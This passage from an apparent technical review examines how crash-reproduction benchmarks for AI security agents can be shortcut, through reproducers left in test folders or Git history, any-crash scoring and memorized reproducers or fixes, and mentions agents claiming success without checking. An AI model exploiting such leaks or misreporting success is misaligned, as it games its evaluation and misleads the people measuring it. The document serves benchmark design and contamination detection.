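2. The pipeline selects the latest vulnerable commit, typically the parent of the fix, and checks that the reproducer crashes it but not the fixed version. It drops cases in which the vulnerable commit is more than ten commits back. About 1,200 remain.
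3. A coding agent receives the fixed version of the project and works out how to build and run its tests. A human expert reviews the result. About 800 remain.
4. An expert checks that the tests run properly and cover the vulnerable code. This left 615 tasks in the first release, and later runs of the pipeline brought the total to 920.

The tests are meant to check that the agent's patch doesn't break anything else. But the third step takes them from the repository after the fix, so they may include a new regression test for the bug. The fourth step keeps only the test suites that cover the code around the bug, which are where a project is most likely to store the reproducer. If the pipeline copies those suites' data files into the vulnerable environment, it undoes the protection that the parent commit provided.

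Shi and colleagues say that the agent cannot edit the test folders or scripts, but they don't say whether it can read them. They instruct the agent to run the validation script in its own environment while it works, which suggests that it often can. With the options given, the script skips only the last of its four checks. The third check runs the developer tests, so the script must be able to access the test files. The script might have permissions that the agent lacks, but the paper describes no such separation.

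It is also unclear how many of these test suites contain a reproducer, because Shi and colleagues selected tests of normal functions and a project may keep its fuzzing inputs elsewhere. In the end-to-end setting, they withheld the recorded reproducer and crash log and instructed agents not to use the network, but they don't mention removing later commits from the Git history. They reviewed 200 randomly sampled attempts by Claude Opus 4.5 and found that some agents claimed success without checking it, but they don't mention any copied inputs.

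The scoring makes stored files more useful as shortcuts. Like an any-crash reward, the first check passes any input that crashes the unpatched program. The next two checks require a patch that stops this crash and passes the tests. Only the fourth, which the benchmark treats as a diagnostic, tests whether the patch also stops the recorded reproducer.

| Model | Passed the first three checks | Also stopped the recorded reproducer |
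|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no cost limit | 62.6% | 26.2% |

About two-thirds of GPT-5.4's successes therefore left the recorded crash in place. Shi and colleagues attribute such results to other vulnerabilities in the same project, or to one flaw that causes several different crashes. This explanation is reasonable and doesn't imply that the agents copied anything, but it does mean that these old builds have many reachable crashes besides the target. Any stored file that causes one of them would pass the first check. The agent would still have to write a patch, but these models succeeded more than 80% of the time in the patch-only setting, where agents receive a reproducer and crash log.

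### Crashing seeds in fuzzer research

Researchers who compare fuzzers have a related problem. If a seed already triggers a bug, a fuzzer can report the bug without searching for it.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (Klees, Ruef and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 32 papers and found that 30 used a non-empty seed corpus. Nine of these assumed valid seeds but didn't explain where they came from, and ten didn't make clear whether the seeds were valid. Readers of those 19 papers can't check whether a seed already crashed the program.

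The choice of seeds greatly affected results even without a leak. In the video tool FFmpeg, the fuzzer AFL found a median of 382.5 crashing inputs in 24 hours when it started from an empty file, but only 102 when it started from a valid generated video. Klees and colleagues advised researchers to publish their seeds and to include the empty file among them. They wanted to compare fuzzers fairly, but an empty seed also rules out a hidden reproducer, except in the rare case where an empty input causes the crash.

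Benchmarks for fuzzers have often included inputs that trigger their bugs. According to *Magma*, the Google Fuzzer Test Suite came with crashing inputs for 87% of its bugs. This did little harm, because a fuzzer starts only from the seeds it receives and doesn't look for other files. An agent given the same package and a command line would have access to those inputs.

*Magma* puts old bugs back into the latest version of a project by undoing the code changes that fixed them, a method called forward-porting. This allows one modern program to contain many old bugs. But undoing a code change doesn't remove the test that came with it, so a reproducer that the project stored years ago is still in its files alongside the bug it triggers.

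According to Kim and Hong's comparison of benchmarks, *Magma*'s seeds come from the latest version of each project. The seeds of FuzzBench, Google's service for comparing fuzzers, come from the version that introduced each bug, before a reproducer for that bug could have been stored. A crashing seed would also distort FuzzBench's results less, since *Magma* describes it as ranking fuzzers only by how much code they reach.

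ARVO's tools automate bug reinsertion, which makes reinserted bugs a convenient source of extra training tasks. A developer who uses them should expect the project's files to contain every regression test for the original bug from the start.

### How often a stored file works

There appears to be no published count of how often a file in a task's environment triggers the target bug. A replay scan, which runs every stored file through the harness, could produce this count, but none of the benchmark papers discussed here reports results from one.

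Results from the *Magma* benchmark give an indirect upper limit on how many of its bugs can be triggered by the seeds alone. In *The Impact of Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues (2026) ran three fuzzers for 24 hours each on the newest version, which has 127 bugs in nine projects. Magma adds a check to the code for each bug that records when an input meets the conditions for triggering it. The fuzzers triggered 43 bugs. If they ran all their seeds, this count includes every bug that a seed triggers, so seeds trigger at most about a third of the 127. The true share is probably well below that, because some of the 43 must have been found by fuzzing. libFuzzer triggered only 10, which suggests a lower limit, although a fuzzer that stops at a crashing seed might miss bugs that later seeds would trigger.

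That limit covers only the seeds given to the fuzzers, not the test folders, Git history or images that an agent might search. It also comes from reinserted bugs, and the surrounding code may have changed enough that an old file no longer triggers the bug. In the ghostpdl experiment, 42 of the 177 original reproducers failed to trigger their reinserted bugs for reasons other than a shallower crash or a patch that couldn't be undone. Hazimeh and colleagues' new version also includes a mode for building a central collection of bug-triggering inputs and crash logs. The collection is meant to show that a fuzzer's results are real, but it could also become another place to find reproducers.

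The chance that a project's stored files include a crashing input probably varies a lot between bugs. Klees and colleagues took 57,142 crashing inputs for cxxfilt, a program that decodes C++ names, and ran each one on 812 versions of the program to see which change stopped the crash. Nearly all of them traced back to nine bugs. One bug accounted for 31,103 inputs, while another had only two. If a developer stored a random sample of those files, it would almost certainly include an input for the first bug and probably miss the second. But if a developer deliberately saves a reproducer, that one file is enough to leak even the rarest bug.

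## Reproducers recalled from training data

Deleting every stored reproducer from a task doesn't stop a model from using one it memorized before the task began. For a model to memorize a reproducer, someone must have published it, the model's developer must have kept it in the training data in a form the model can read, and the model must have learned it well enough to write it out. Most reproducers for known bugs have been published, but far fewer are likely to meet the other two conditions.

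### Public sources of reproducers

Most crash-reward tasks use bugs with a known fix, so their OSS-Fuzz reports are normally public. For open bugs, OSS-Fuzz's *Bug disclosure guidelines* give developers up to 14 days beyond the usual 90 if they have scheduled a patch. Project Zero (2019), Google's team of vulnerability researchers, waits 30 days after a fix that meets its own 90-day deadline before disclosing the bug.

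Once a report is public, anyone can download its reproducer without logging in, which OSS-Fuzz requires for private issues. But the reproducer is a separate file from the report's text. librsvg's *OSS-Fuzz*, a guide for developers of an SVG drawing library, describes a page for each crash that has a stack trace and links to the reduced input. A web crawler that saves only the page's text would collect the stack trace but not the reproducer.

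The text of a bug report can also become public before the reproducer does. A public GNU mailing-list archive holds a report that OSS-Fuzz (2022) sent by email, with a notice that the issue would open after 90 days. Anyone could read such a message while the reproducer still required a login.

Projects also publish reproducers themselves. *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a benchmark for open-ended bug discovery, collected them from issue trackers, pull requests and security advisories as well as from OSS-Fuzz. A bug reporter may paste a short text reproducer into the discussion, where it becomes ordinary web text, or attach a binary file, which appears on the page only as a link. syzbot, Google's fuzzing service for the Linux kernel, publishes many of its reproducers as C programs, which are also ordinary text.

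Some developers put exploits into training data on purpose. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on exploits for more than 4,500 CVEs, taken from the public archive Exploit-DB. About 18% of the CVEs involved memory errors. A stronger model first rewrote each exploit, using the original as guidance, so the training data may not contain the exact original text. The best training run went through the data ten times, and such repetition encourages memorization. On separate test CVEs, the model's exploits for remote code execution improved from 6.58 to 9.38 points out of 26. Chen and colleagues didn't report whether the model could reproduce its training exploits from memory.

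Archives now also contain model-written exploits, which later models may train on. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *A Systematic Study on Generating Web Vulnerability Proof-of-Concepts Using Large Language Models* that Exploit-DB and the US National Vulnerability Database accepted 23 of the exploits they generated.

Reproducers can also enter training data through benchmark papers. Wang and colleagues print a full hex dump of the 17-byte GraphicsMagick reproducer, next to the command the agent used to write its own working version. *Co-RedTeam* (2026), a paper on security agents, reprints the description of that bug. Shi and colleagues, who have also released their benchmark's data, illustrate the benchmark with an overflow in the same function. Training data that includes recent security papers could therefore contain this bug several times.

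### What a model can store

Language models read and write text, and some reproducers are already text, such as JavaScript for a browser engine, SQL for a database, or an SVG image. These appear in training data in the exact form the harness takes as input. A font or JPEG file contains bytes that don't correspond to readable characters, and developers assembling training text usually discard such files. A model can learn those bytes only if somebody wrote them out as text, for example as a hex dump, as an array in a regression test, or in base64, which encodes every three bytes as four characters.

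An agent with a command line can decode a remembered base64 string into a file with one command. Length is a bigger obstacle. According to Shi and colleagues, the median reproducer in CyberGym-E2E is 523 bytes and the largest is 1,048,576 bytes, which would take 700 and about 1.4 million characters in base64. If one website shows the file in hex and another in base64, the two strings look so different that training on one does little to help a model memorize the other. The same can be true of an original reproducer and its reduced version.

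Small errors add up quickly in a long file. Suppose a model recalls each byte correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it writes n bytes without an error is

pⁿ

With p = 0.99, the model would get a 17-byte file right 84% of the time but a 523-byte file only 0.5% of the time. With p = 0.999, it would get the 523-byte file right 59% of the time.

This estimate may be too pessimistic, because a crash usually doesn't depend on every byte. The GraphicsMagick agent's file worked even though its last byte differed from the recorded one. An agent can also test a nearly correct file and repair it. But if a length field or checksum is wrong, the program may reject the file before reaching the bug.

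A long file is easier to remember if it is repetitive. A file of a million opening brackets is about a megabyte, but a model can produce it with a one-line script.

### Repetition, model size and prompt length

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models given the beginning of a passage from their training data would continue it word for word. Memorization increased with model size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and prompt length. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic, so every doubling of a factor added about the same amount of memorization.

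Models have grown since then, but many binary reproducers probably appear in readable form only once, if at all. A regression test written as text is much more likely to be memorized, because every fork of the project and every Linux distribution that packages the source code may contain a copy.

A longer prompt can also help a model recall a regression test, if the prompt matches the text that preceded the test in training. An agent that opens a project's test file from before the fix sees the lines that would precede the new test in later versions. If the model memorized a later version, those lines could lead it to reproduce the missing test.

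A model may be able to recite leaked test data without using it to score higher. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) cites work by Magar and Schwartz in which some of the data that models had memorized did not improve their scores. The benefit from leaked data depended on the model's size, the learning rate and when in training the data appeared.

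Evidence on newer code models is mixed. *ASAD* (2026), a study of debugging agents, cites research that ranked Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, as the bug benchmark with the highest memorization risk. The same research showed that for Llama 3 and Mistral models, unlike older models, the benchmark's text was about as hard to predict as unseen code. *ASAD* adds that its agents repaired at most 32.5% of the bugs, and argues that memorized solutions should have given a nearly perfect score. That argument is weak, because a model could have memorized only a few fixes. Averages over a whole benchmark could also hide those few.

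### Recalling the fix or the location

A model that does not remember the reproducer may still remember how developers fixed the bug or where it was, both of which are easier to memorize. In the benchmarks by Wang and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, the median patch changes seven lines in one file. Those lines are text and usually remain in later versions of the project. The location can be as short as a function name, which may also appear in stack traces, commit messages and change logs.

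An agent that remembers the fix for a bug knows what an input has to do to trigger it. If the patch added a check that a block is at least five bytes long, the input needs a shorter block. The agent must still work out the file format and get the program to reach the faulty code, so rewarding it for this input would encourage both recalling fixes and constructing inputs.

CyberGym's two most informative levels, which add the stack trace and then the patch, give a rough idea of how much each kind of recall could help. Judging by GPT-4.1's results, perfect memory of the location would have raised that model's success rate by about four percentage points, and perfect memory of both the location and the fix by about eight. Perfect memory of the reproducers would have let it solve every task. The gains may be quite different for stronger models.

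Knowing where a vulnerability is helps more when the task has no description, because naming the right function is then a large part of the work. *RustMizan* (2026), a benchmark of vulnerabilities in Rust programs, shows that memorization can inflate scores for identifying the vulnerable lines. Deliberately fine-tuning models on the benchmark raised these scores, and altering the code removed up to 71.2 points of the inflation.

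A remembered bug can also be mistaken for a new discovery. In tests for *MobileCybench* (2026), a benchmark of mobile apps, an agent using GPT-5.6-Sol triggered a vulnerability in ownCloud's Android app that had been public for more than two years before the model's training cutoff. The result doesn't show whether the model found the flaw or remembered it.

### Success by reproducer length

If models are recalling reproducers byte for byte, they should do best on tasks where the reproducer is short. At first sight, Wang and colleagues' results for two 2025 models fit this prediction.

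| Length of the recorded reproducer | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Under 10 bytes | 43.5% | 55.3% |
| 10 to 99 bytes | 11.1% | 22.9% |
| 100 to 999 bytes | 5.4% | 14.5% |
| 1,000 to 9,999 bytes | 6.4% | 9.5% |
| 10,000 to 99,999 bytes | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| 100,000 bytes or more | 2.7% | 12.3% |

Guessing would produce the same initial drop. There are only 256 possible one-byte files, and a program that crashes on a very short input may crash on many of them. An agent that worked out the crash by itself would also produce the drop, because a program that can crash after reading eight bytes has usually done little parsing, so the agent has few conditions to satisfy. Wang and colleagues favour this last explanation, but the drop alone can't distinguish between the three.

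Claude Sonnet 4 did about as well on reproducers over 100,000 bytes as on those between 100 and 999 bytes. Byte-for-byte recall should almost never work at the larger size, except on very repetitive files, so the model probably built its own inputs. These may have been much shorter than the recorded reproducers, which are only the files that the fuzzer happened to find.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, Ding and Wu (2026) ran GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, on all 1,507 tasks with the agent's web tools turned off, and it passed 1,286 (85.3%). They don't break this result down by reproducer length, but Wang and colleagues report that 65.7% of the tasks, about 990, have reproducers longer than 100 bytes. Even if all 221 of GLM-5.3's failures were among those, it solved more than 77% of them.

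That result doesn't rule out recall, but another part of the study limits how many passes exact recall could explain. Ding and Wu compared the crashes from GLM-5.3's inputs with the recorded ones by error type and the top three project functions in the stack trace. Of the 1,286 passing inputs, 782 matched. An exact copy of the recorded reproducer would normally match, so exact copies can account for at most about 61% of the passes, excluding any crash reports too incomplete to compare. The true share is probably much smaller, since an input the model built without recalling the reproducer will often crash in the same place if it triggers the same bug.

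### Asking models what they remember

A more direct test is to ask the model for the answer without giving it enough information to work it out. The results depend heavily on what the prompt contains.

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 only a CVE number and asked for an exploit. The exploits didn't match the actual vulnerabilities in affected software, vulnerability type or attack method, so the team concluded that memorization had a negligible influence on the study's results. The study covered 100 vulnerabilities in web applications, where an exploit is typically a short request or script and should be easier to memorize than a binary file. But the study gives no counts for this test, and a CVE number alone is a weak prompt because a model might have memorized an exploit without connecting it to the number.

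*Sifting the Noise* (2026), a study of agents that filter false alarms from security scanners, used a similarly weak prompt. It gave three models only the identifier of a test case from the OWASP Benchmark and asked whether the case was vulnerable. Accuracy was between 49.8% and 51.6%, no better than guessing. This result is good evidence that the models hadn't memorized the list of answers, but the prompt doesn't test whether they had memorized the code.

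Models have produced some answers when given longer prompts. *Reveree* (2026) tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles whose solution is a short string called a flag. The models received only each challenge's description, without the program they would need to analyse. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for 7.4% of challenges from picoCTF, a public competition, and part of the flag for 25.9%. These percentages would fit a set of 27 challenges, in which case 7.4% is two flags. No model gave an exact flag on the NYU-CTF set. Exact recall was uncommon even for these short text answers, and it varied between sets.

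The most persistent probe is an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 bug reports from open-source Python projects for which a model must write the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how GPT-5 prompted GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 received the identifier, description, real fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce what it had memorized, and could change the instructions, the question and even the opening words of the answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information the other model had revealed. Another model checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much in its prompts.

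All three models could reproduce the real fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks:

- Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task identifier, recited details of the bug report and the corrected pattern for checking usernames in the web framework Django.
- Claude Opus 4.5, given an identifier and a short summary of the change, quoted the comment and the four lines of code that the fix had removed from the astronomy library Astropy. Those lines were in the project before the fix, so an agent working on the task would see them anyway.
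- GPT-5.2, given an identifier and part of the description, wrote the two lines that the fix had added to Django's login code.

OpenAI calls GPT-5.2's answer the exact fix, but the model put the two lines in the wrong place. In the real fix, they come after the code that looks for a username supplied under another name. GPT-5.2 put them before that code, so the function would stop too early when a username was supplied that way. The model recalled the fix but not its exact position. An agent with the source code could easily notice and correct this, but a misplaced byte in a binary file is much harder to spot.

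Memorized training data also helped in ordinary use. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't mention. The model's reasoning included the parameter's name and a suggestion that Django had added it around version 4.1, which was correct.

OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks produced strong evidence of memorization. The same method found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, and no model produced a complete fix word for word. Even so, the audit shows that a failed one-line prompt is poor evidence that a model remembers nothing. Given its results, frontier models probably also remember some of the fixes behind crash tasks, which come from similarly popular open-source projects. The results are much weaker evidence that models remember binary reproducers, which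 appear less often as text.

Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for crash reproducers. Wang and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both looked for memorization indirectly, by comparing each model's success on bugs from before and after its knowledge cutoff. A direct test could give a model the project, the harness name and the bug description, but no source code or tools, and ask for the reproducer in hex. The answer would need to be run on the pre-patch build as well as compared with the recorded bytes, because an imperfect copy may still cause the crash. For very short reproducers, the test would also need a control group of bugs whose reproducers were never public, to measure how often a model succeeds by guessing.

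Ding and Wu's audit includes some good candidates for such a probe. They judged that in 110 CyberGym tasks, the description and patch concern a different bug from the one the recorded reproducer triggers. GLM-5.3 passed 70 of these tasks, and in 38 of them its input triggered the reproducer's bug, not the one described. The agent may have searched widely and found the easiest crash to reach, and some labels may be wrong. But recall could also produce this result, and a model that followed the description would have had no reason to look for the other bug.

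## Selecting bugs by date

A model can't have memorized a reproducer that didn't exist when its developer collected the training data. Task builders can therefore keep only bugs disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff, or keep all the bugs and check whether the model does worse on the later ones, as it should if memory was helping. Both methods need a date for the bug and a date for the model, and a mistake in either date can let a memorized reproducer through.

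### Dating the bug

A bug from OSS-Fuzz has at least five dates, which can be years apart.

| Date | What becomes public | Problem with using it as the bug's date |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Usually nothing | Discards bugs whose reproducers came out after the cutoff |
| Regression test | The reproducer, or text that can be turned into it | Misses a reproducer that OSS-Fuzz had already disclosed |
| Fix commit | The location and cause of the bug | Misses a reproducer disclosed while the bug was open |
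| Disclosure | The reproducer, as a download | Misses a test or fix committed earlier |
| CVE entry | A description, often with links | Usually comes after the fix, so it misses most leaks |

Suppose a project commits a fix and its regression test in April, a model's training data ends in June, and the CVE entry appears in August. A filter based on CVE dates would accept the bug as new, although the reproducer had been public for two months before the cutoff. *JavaVulBench* (2026), a benchmark of Java vulnerabilities, uses CVE dates to divide its bugs into "risky" and "clean" for each model, which is a weak choice for crash tasks.

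Selecting bugs by fix date fails for bugs that stay open a long time. The reproducer for the libheif overflow was available for much of the two years before the real fix. A model built during that time could have trained on the reproducer, but a filter based on the fix date would treat the bug as new.

Wang et al. and Shi et al. both select bugs by disclosure date. This works well when developers fix a bug promptly, because OSS-Fuzz opens the issue soon after it verifies the fix, but less well when somebody committed a failing test weeks earlier.

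The safest choice is the earliest date any of this material became public. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a benchmark built from biomedical papers, dates each paper by its first appearance anywhere, including on preprint servers, and excluded 95 candidates as a result. For crash tasks, a builder would also need to check duplicate reports, since an earlier report of the same bug may have made a different reproducer public.

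### Dating the model

Developers publish knowledge cutoffs to tell users when a model's answers may be out of date. According to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025), a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that the model saw no later data, and the real cutoff can be a few months later. The stated date may cover only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on generated code, gives the example of Nemotron 3 Ultra, whose pretraining data ends in September 2025 but whose later training data runs to May 2026. The model's release date is a safer limit, but using it excludes even more bugs.

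A stated cutoff can also be too late. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tested models on dated facts and found that the reliable knowledge of GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, ended in September 2023, ten months before the declared date. *Dated Data* (2024) traces such gaps partly to web crawls that contain old versions of pages. When the cutoff is used to filter out bugs the model may have seen, this error only causes the filter to discard some usable bugs. In a before-and-after comparison, it puts bugs the model hardly saw into the "before" group, which makes any effect of memorization look smaller.

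Some developers give only the month of a model's training cutoff, or no date. When only the month is known, *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) leaves out every vulnerability published in that month. *Beyond Passing Tests* found no stated cutoff for DeepSeek, Qwen or Z.ai models in the sources it examined, while *BioStudyBench* lists one for a model from each of the three developers. A company that trains its own base model can search its training data for the reproducers instead of relying on dates.

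### Before-and-after results on crash tasks

Wang and colleagues split CyberGym's 1,507 bugs into those from before and after each model's cutoff and compared success rates on the two groups. They included the four models with more than 50 bugs after the cutoff. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the date made no difference. The last column, calculated from the group sizes, gives the smallest gap that the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting.

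| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | p (Fisher's exact test) | Gap the test would reliably find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 0.13 | 7 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | 0.87 | 10 points |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | 0.86 | 7 points |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | 0.77 | 4 points |

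None of the differences is statistically significant, and Wang and colleagues conclude that contamination has no strong effect on CyberGym. They also argue that reproducing a bug takes complex reasoning that isn't in public training data, and cite low success rates as evidence. That evidence is now out of date, because newer models solve most of the benchmark.

The test was too weak to rule out a sizeable effect. For GPT-4.1, the standard error of the difference is

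√(0.094 × 0.906 × (1/1,365 + 1/142)) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points, where 0.094 is the model's success rate on all 1,507 bugs. A reliable test at the usual 5% threshold needs a gap of about 2.8 standard errors, which is about 7 points. Since GPT-4.1 solved only 9.7% of the earlier bugs, memorization would have had to produce nearly three-quarters of those successes for the test to find it reliably. The observed drop of 4.1 points is 42% of the earlier rate. Allowing for chance, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a rise of 1 point to a drop of 9.

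The o4-mini comparison could hardly have detected memorization. Even if the model had memorized every answer it got right and failed on all 142 later bugs, the p-value would have been about 0.07.

The nearly equal rates for the other three models are evidence against a large effect common to all models. But the three results aren't independent, because the later bugs are largely the same for each model. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* declined to pool its results for this reason. Its 16 post-cutoff attempts in each setting covered only three distinct vulnerabilities.

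Shi and colleagues made the same comparison on CyberGym-E2E.

| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | p (Fisher's exact test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, $10 limit | 19.4% | 18.8% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no cost limit | 34.2% | 34.8% | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2, $10 limit | 21.7% | 13.0% | 0.19 |

They call the results before and after the cutoff statistically indistinguishable and say this agrees with other security benchmarks where memorization had no significant effect. They don't give group sizes, but the published rates and p-values are consistent with about 69 later bugs for Opus 4.5 and 46 for GPT-5.2, which solved six of them. With so few bugs, the test could reliably detect only a gap of at least about 17 points for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's observed drop is 40% of its earlier rate, similar to GPT-4.1's drop.

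This comparison may also use the wrong dates. CyberGym-E2E gives credit for finding any bug, but Shi and colleagues sorted the tasks by when the recorded bug was disclosed. In the main results for Opus 4.5, 19.2% of attempts passed the first three checks, but only 7.6% also stopped the recorded reproducer. So in most successful attempts, the agent may have found a different bug, which could have become public on the other side of the cutoff.

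*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested an agent without internet access on 100 Linux kernel bugs, grouped by the date of the fix. The agent was given the fix, so remembering it would have added little. In one configuration, the agent succeeded on 48.3% of the 58 earlier bugs and 45.2% of the 42 later ones. In another, its success rate fell from 58.6% to 52.4%. Neither drop is statistically significant, but a sample this small would reliably reveal only a gap of about 28 points or more.

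The study's results for inputs that worked on the first attempt are more useful, because recall should be easiest to see there. Six of these 16 successes were on bugs fixed after the cutoff, close to the seven or so expected if date made no difference. There is therefore no sign that first-time successes came mainly from memory, but a sample of 16 could hide a moderate effect.

A non-significant result doesn't establish that two rates are equal. To argue that they are, researchers would choose in advance the largest gap they consider harmless, then show that the true gap is probably smaller, as Zhang did for weak Python tests. CyberGym would need well over a thousand later bugs to reliably detect even a 3-point gap for a model like GPT-4.1.

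### Whether later bugs are equally hard

A before-and-after comparison also assumes that the two groups of bugs are equally difficult. If the later bugs are easier, that can hide an effect of memorization, and if they are harder, even a model that remembers nothing will do worse on them.

In OSS-Fuzz, the bugs left in an old project may be hard to reach after years of fuzzing. But when somebody adds a new project or harness, the fuzzer tends to find the easy bugs first.

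Wang and colleagues checked one aspect of difficulty, the length of the recorded reproducer, and found similar distributions before and after each cutoff. However, ARVO supplied CyberGym's bugs up to July 2024, and the team collected the 139 newer ones itself. Almost all of the 142 bugs dated after GPT-4.1's cutoff must therefore be ones the team collected. Comparing bugs before and after that cutoff is nearly the same as comparing two ways of collecting bugs, and the bugs collected in each way could differ in more than reproducer length.

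*Patch-to-PoC* made a more relevant check. Bugs that depend on the timing of simultaneous operations were much harder for its agent, which in one configuration succeeded on 20.8% of them, compared with 55.3% of other bugs. They made up almost the same share of the dataset before and after the cutoff, at 24.1% and 23.8%.

A better design would compare models with different cutoffs on the same bugs. CyberGym has 54 bugs disclosed between GPT-4.1's cutoff in June 2024 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at the end of October. If Claude's advantage over GPT-4.1 were larger on those bugs than on bugs disclosed after both cutoffs, difficulty alone would be a poor explanation for the difference. At these success rates, 54 bugs are too few for a firm answer, but the method would work with a larger set.

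Even with perfectly matched bugs, some uses of memory don't show up in success rates. A model that recalls a reproducer it could have built itself scores no higher, but training would still reinforce the recall.

### Open-source and closed-source code

*Should We Evaluate LLM Based Security Analysis Approaches on Open Source Systems?* (Dozono, Engesser and colleagues, 2025) used code that had never been public instead of selecting bugs by date. It tested five models on 100 vulnerabilities from open-source Java projects and 35 from Teamscale, a commercial code-analysis program. For each vulnerability, the model received the files that the real fix had changed and had to name the vulnerable methods. It got credit if at least one method it named was in the fix.

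The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of vulnerabilities found with the share of warnings that were correct. Every model's F1 was lower on the closed-source code, by about 20 points on average.

| Model | F1, open source | F1, closed source | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.0002 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.09 |
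| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| o3-mini | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.004 |

Dozono and colleagues present this as evidence that contamination inflates scores, but caution that a single commercial program may be unusual. Its vulnerabilities may be harder, and a larger share of them involved access control (25 of 35, compared with 46 of the 100 open-source ones). GPT-4o did slightly better on the closed-source injection flaws than on the open-source ones. The drop is too consistent to dismiss, but we can't attribute all of it to memorization.

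The study also split its open-source bugs into 81 CVEs from before 2023 and 19 from 2023 onwards. o3-mini's F1 fell from 0.70 on the older bugs to 0.44 on the newer ones (p = 0.03), but the results for the five models together were inconclusive. Dozono and colleagues point out that the vulnerable code may be older than the CVE, so a model could have trained on the code even if the CVE was reported after its training.

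The dividing line is a bigger problem, because the split mostly compares older public bugs with newer public bugs. Of the 19 later CVEs, 18 are from 2023, so they were public before the two Claude models' cutoffs in April and October 2024. The other models' cutoffs were in October and November 2023, after most of that year had passed.

The 20-point drop doesn't show how much memorization inflates crash rewards, because a detection answer can be as short as a method name, which a model may remember from a fix or a CVE report. *Beyond Passing Tests* cites research in which models given only the text of a bug report named the faulty file with up to 76% accuracy on SWE-bench Verified, but only up to 53% on other repositories. CyberGym's descriptions often give the bug's approximate location anyway, and the agent must still build a working input. *AgentXploit* (2026), a study of attacks on AI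 agents, similarly argues that recalling a vulnerability's description isn't enough in its own tests, because an attack has to succeed in a running program.

But CyberGym's earlier and later bugs both come from public projects whose older code the models have probably seen. If knowing a project helps a model with any bug in it, the model will do better on both groups, and splitting the bugs by date won't reveal that advantage.

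*Sifting the Noise* reports an F1 of 95.5% for filtering false alarms in five OSS-Fuzz projects, using vulnerabilities fixed 10 to 12 months after the model's cutoff. This shows that the agent could judge new bugs well, but without a matching score on older bugs from the same projects, it doesn't show how much memorization would have improved the result.

### Models from late 2026

No one appears to have published a comparison of how well the newest models reproduce crashes from bugs disclosed before and after their cutoffs. CyberGym can't provide one, because all its bugs were disclosed before those cutoffs. Its latest bug was disclosed on April 21, 2025, and the cutoffs listed in *BioStudyBench* run from September 2025 for Qwen3.8 27B to June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5.

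With enough new bugs, the comparison would be more informative than it was in 2025. For a model that solves about 85% of the tasks, as GLM-5.3 did in Ding and Wu's run, groups of 1,365 and 142 bugs would be enough to reliably detect a gap of about 9 points, or roughly a tenth of the model's successes, compared with nearly three-quarters for GPT-4.1. But a strong model can solve many of the tasks it has memorized without using that memory, which would shrink the gap.

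New benchmarks in related fields contain few recent bugs. *SIExBench* (2026), a set of flaws that expose sensitive information, has 105 bugs from before February 16, 2026, and 56 from after. That date is the latest cutoff among its three models, and using it for all of them keeps the later group the same for every model.

The best evidence on memorization in current models comes from ordinary code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, gave models the first 40% of a code change and asked them to continue it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reproduced 15.1% of the benchmark's changes almost word for word, and 14.5% of other changes made to the same projects before the model's training cutoff. It had therefore memorized a good deal of public code, but was about as likely to have memorized a benchmark change as any other. The study found that models were not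 measurably more likely to pass tasks in projects they had memorized, but notes that this doesn't prove there is no effect.

### Date filters in training

Training needs many more bugs than a benchmark does. The 139 newer bugs in CyberGym cover almost nine months, or about 16 a month after quality checks. At that rate, six months would yield fewer than 100 bugs. Xiaomi's training uses roughly 63 vulnerability tasks per step, so those bugs would last less than two steps without repetition. The 30 steps charted in *MiMo-V2.6* would use about 1,900 tasks.

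Looser quality checks would yield more bugs, since Xiaomi counts tens of thousands in OSS-Fuzz. But if those bugs were spread evenly over the service's ten years, a six-month window would still exclude 95% of them.

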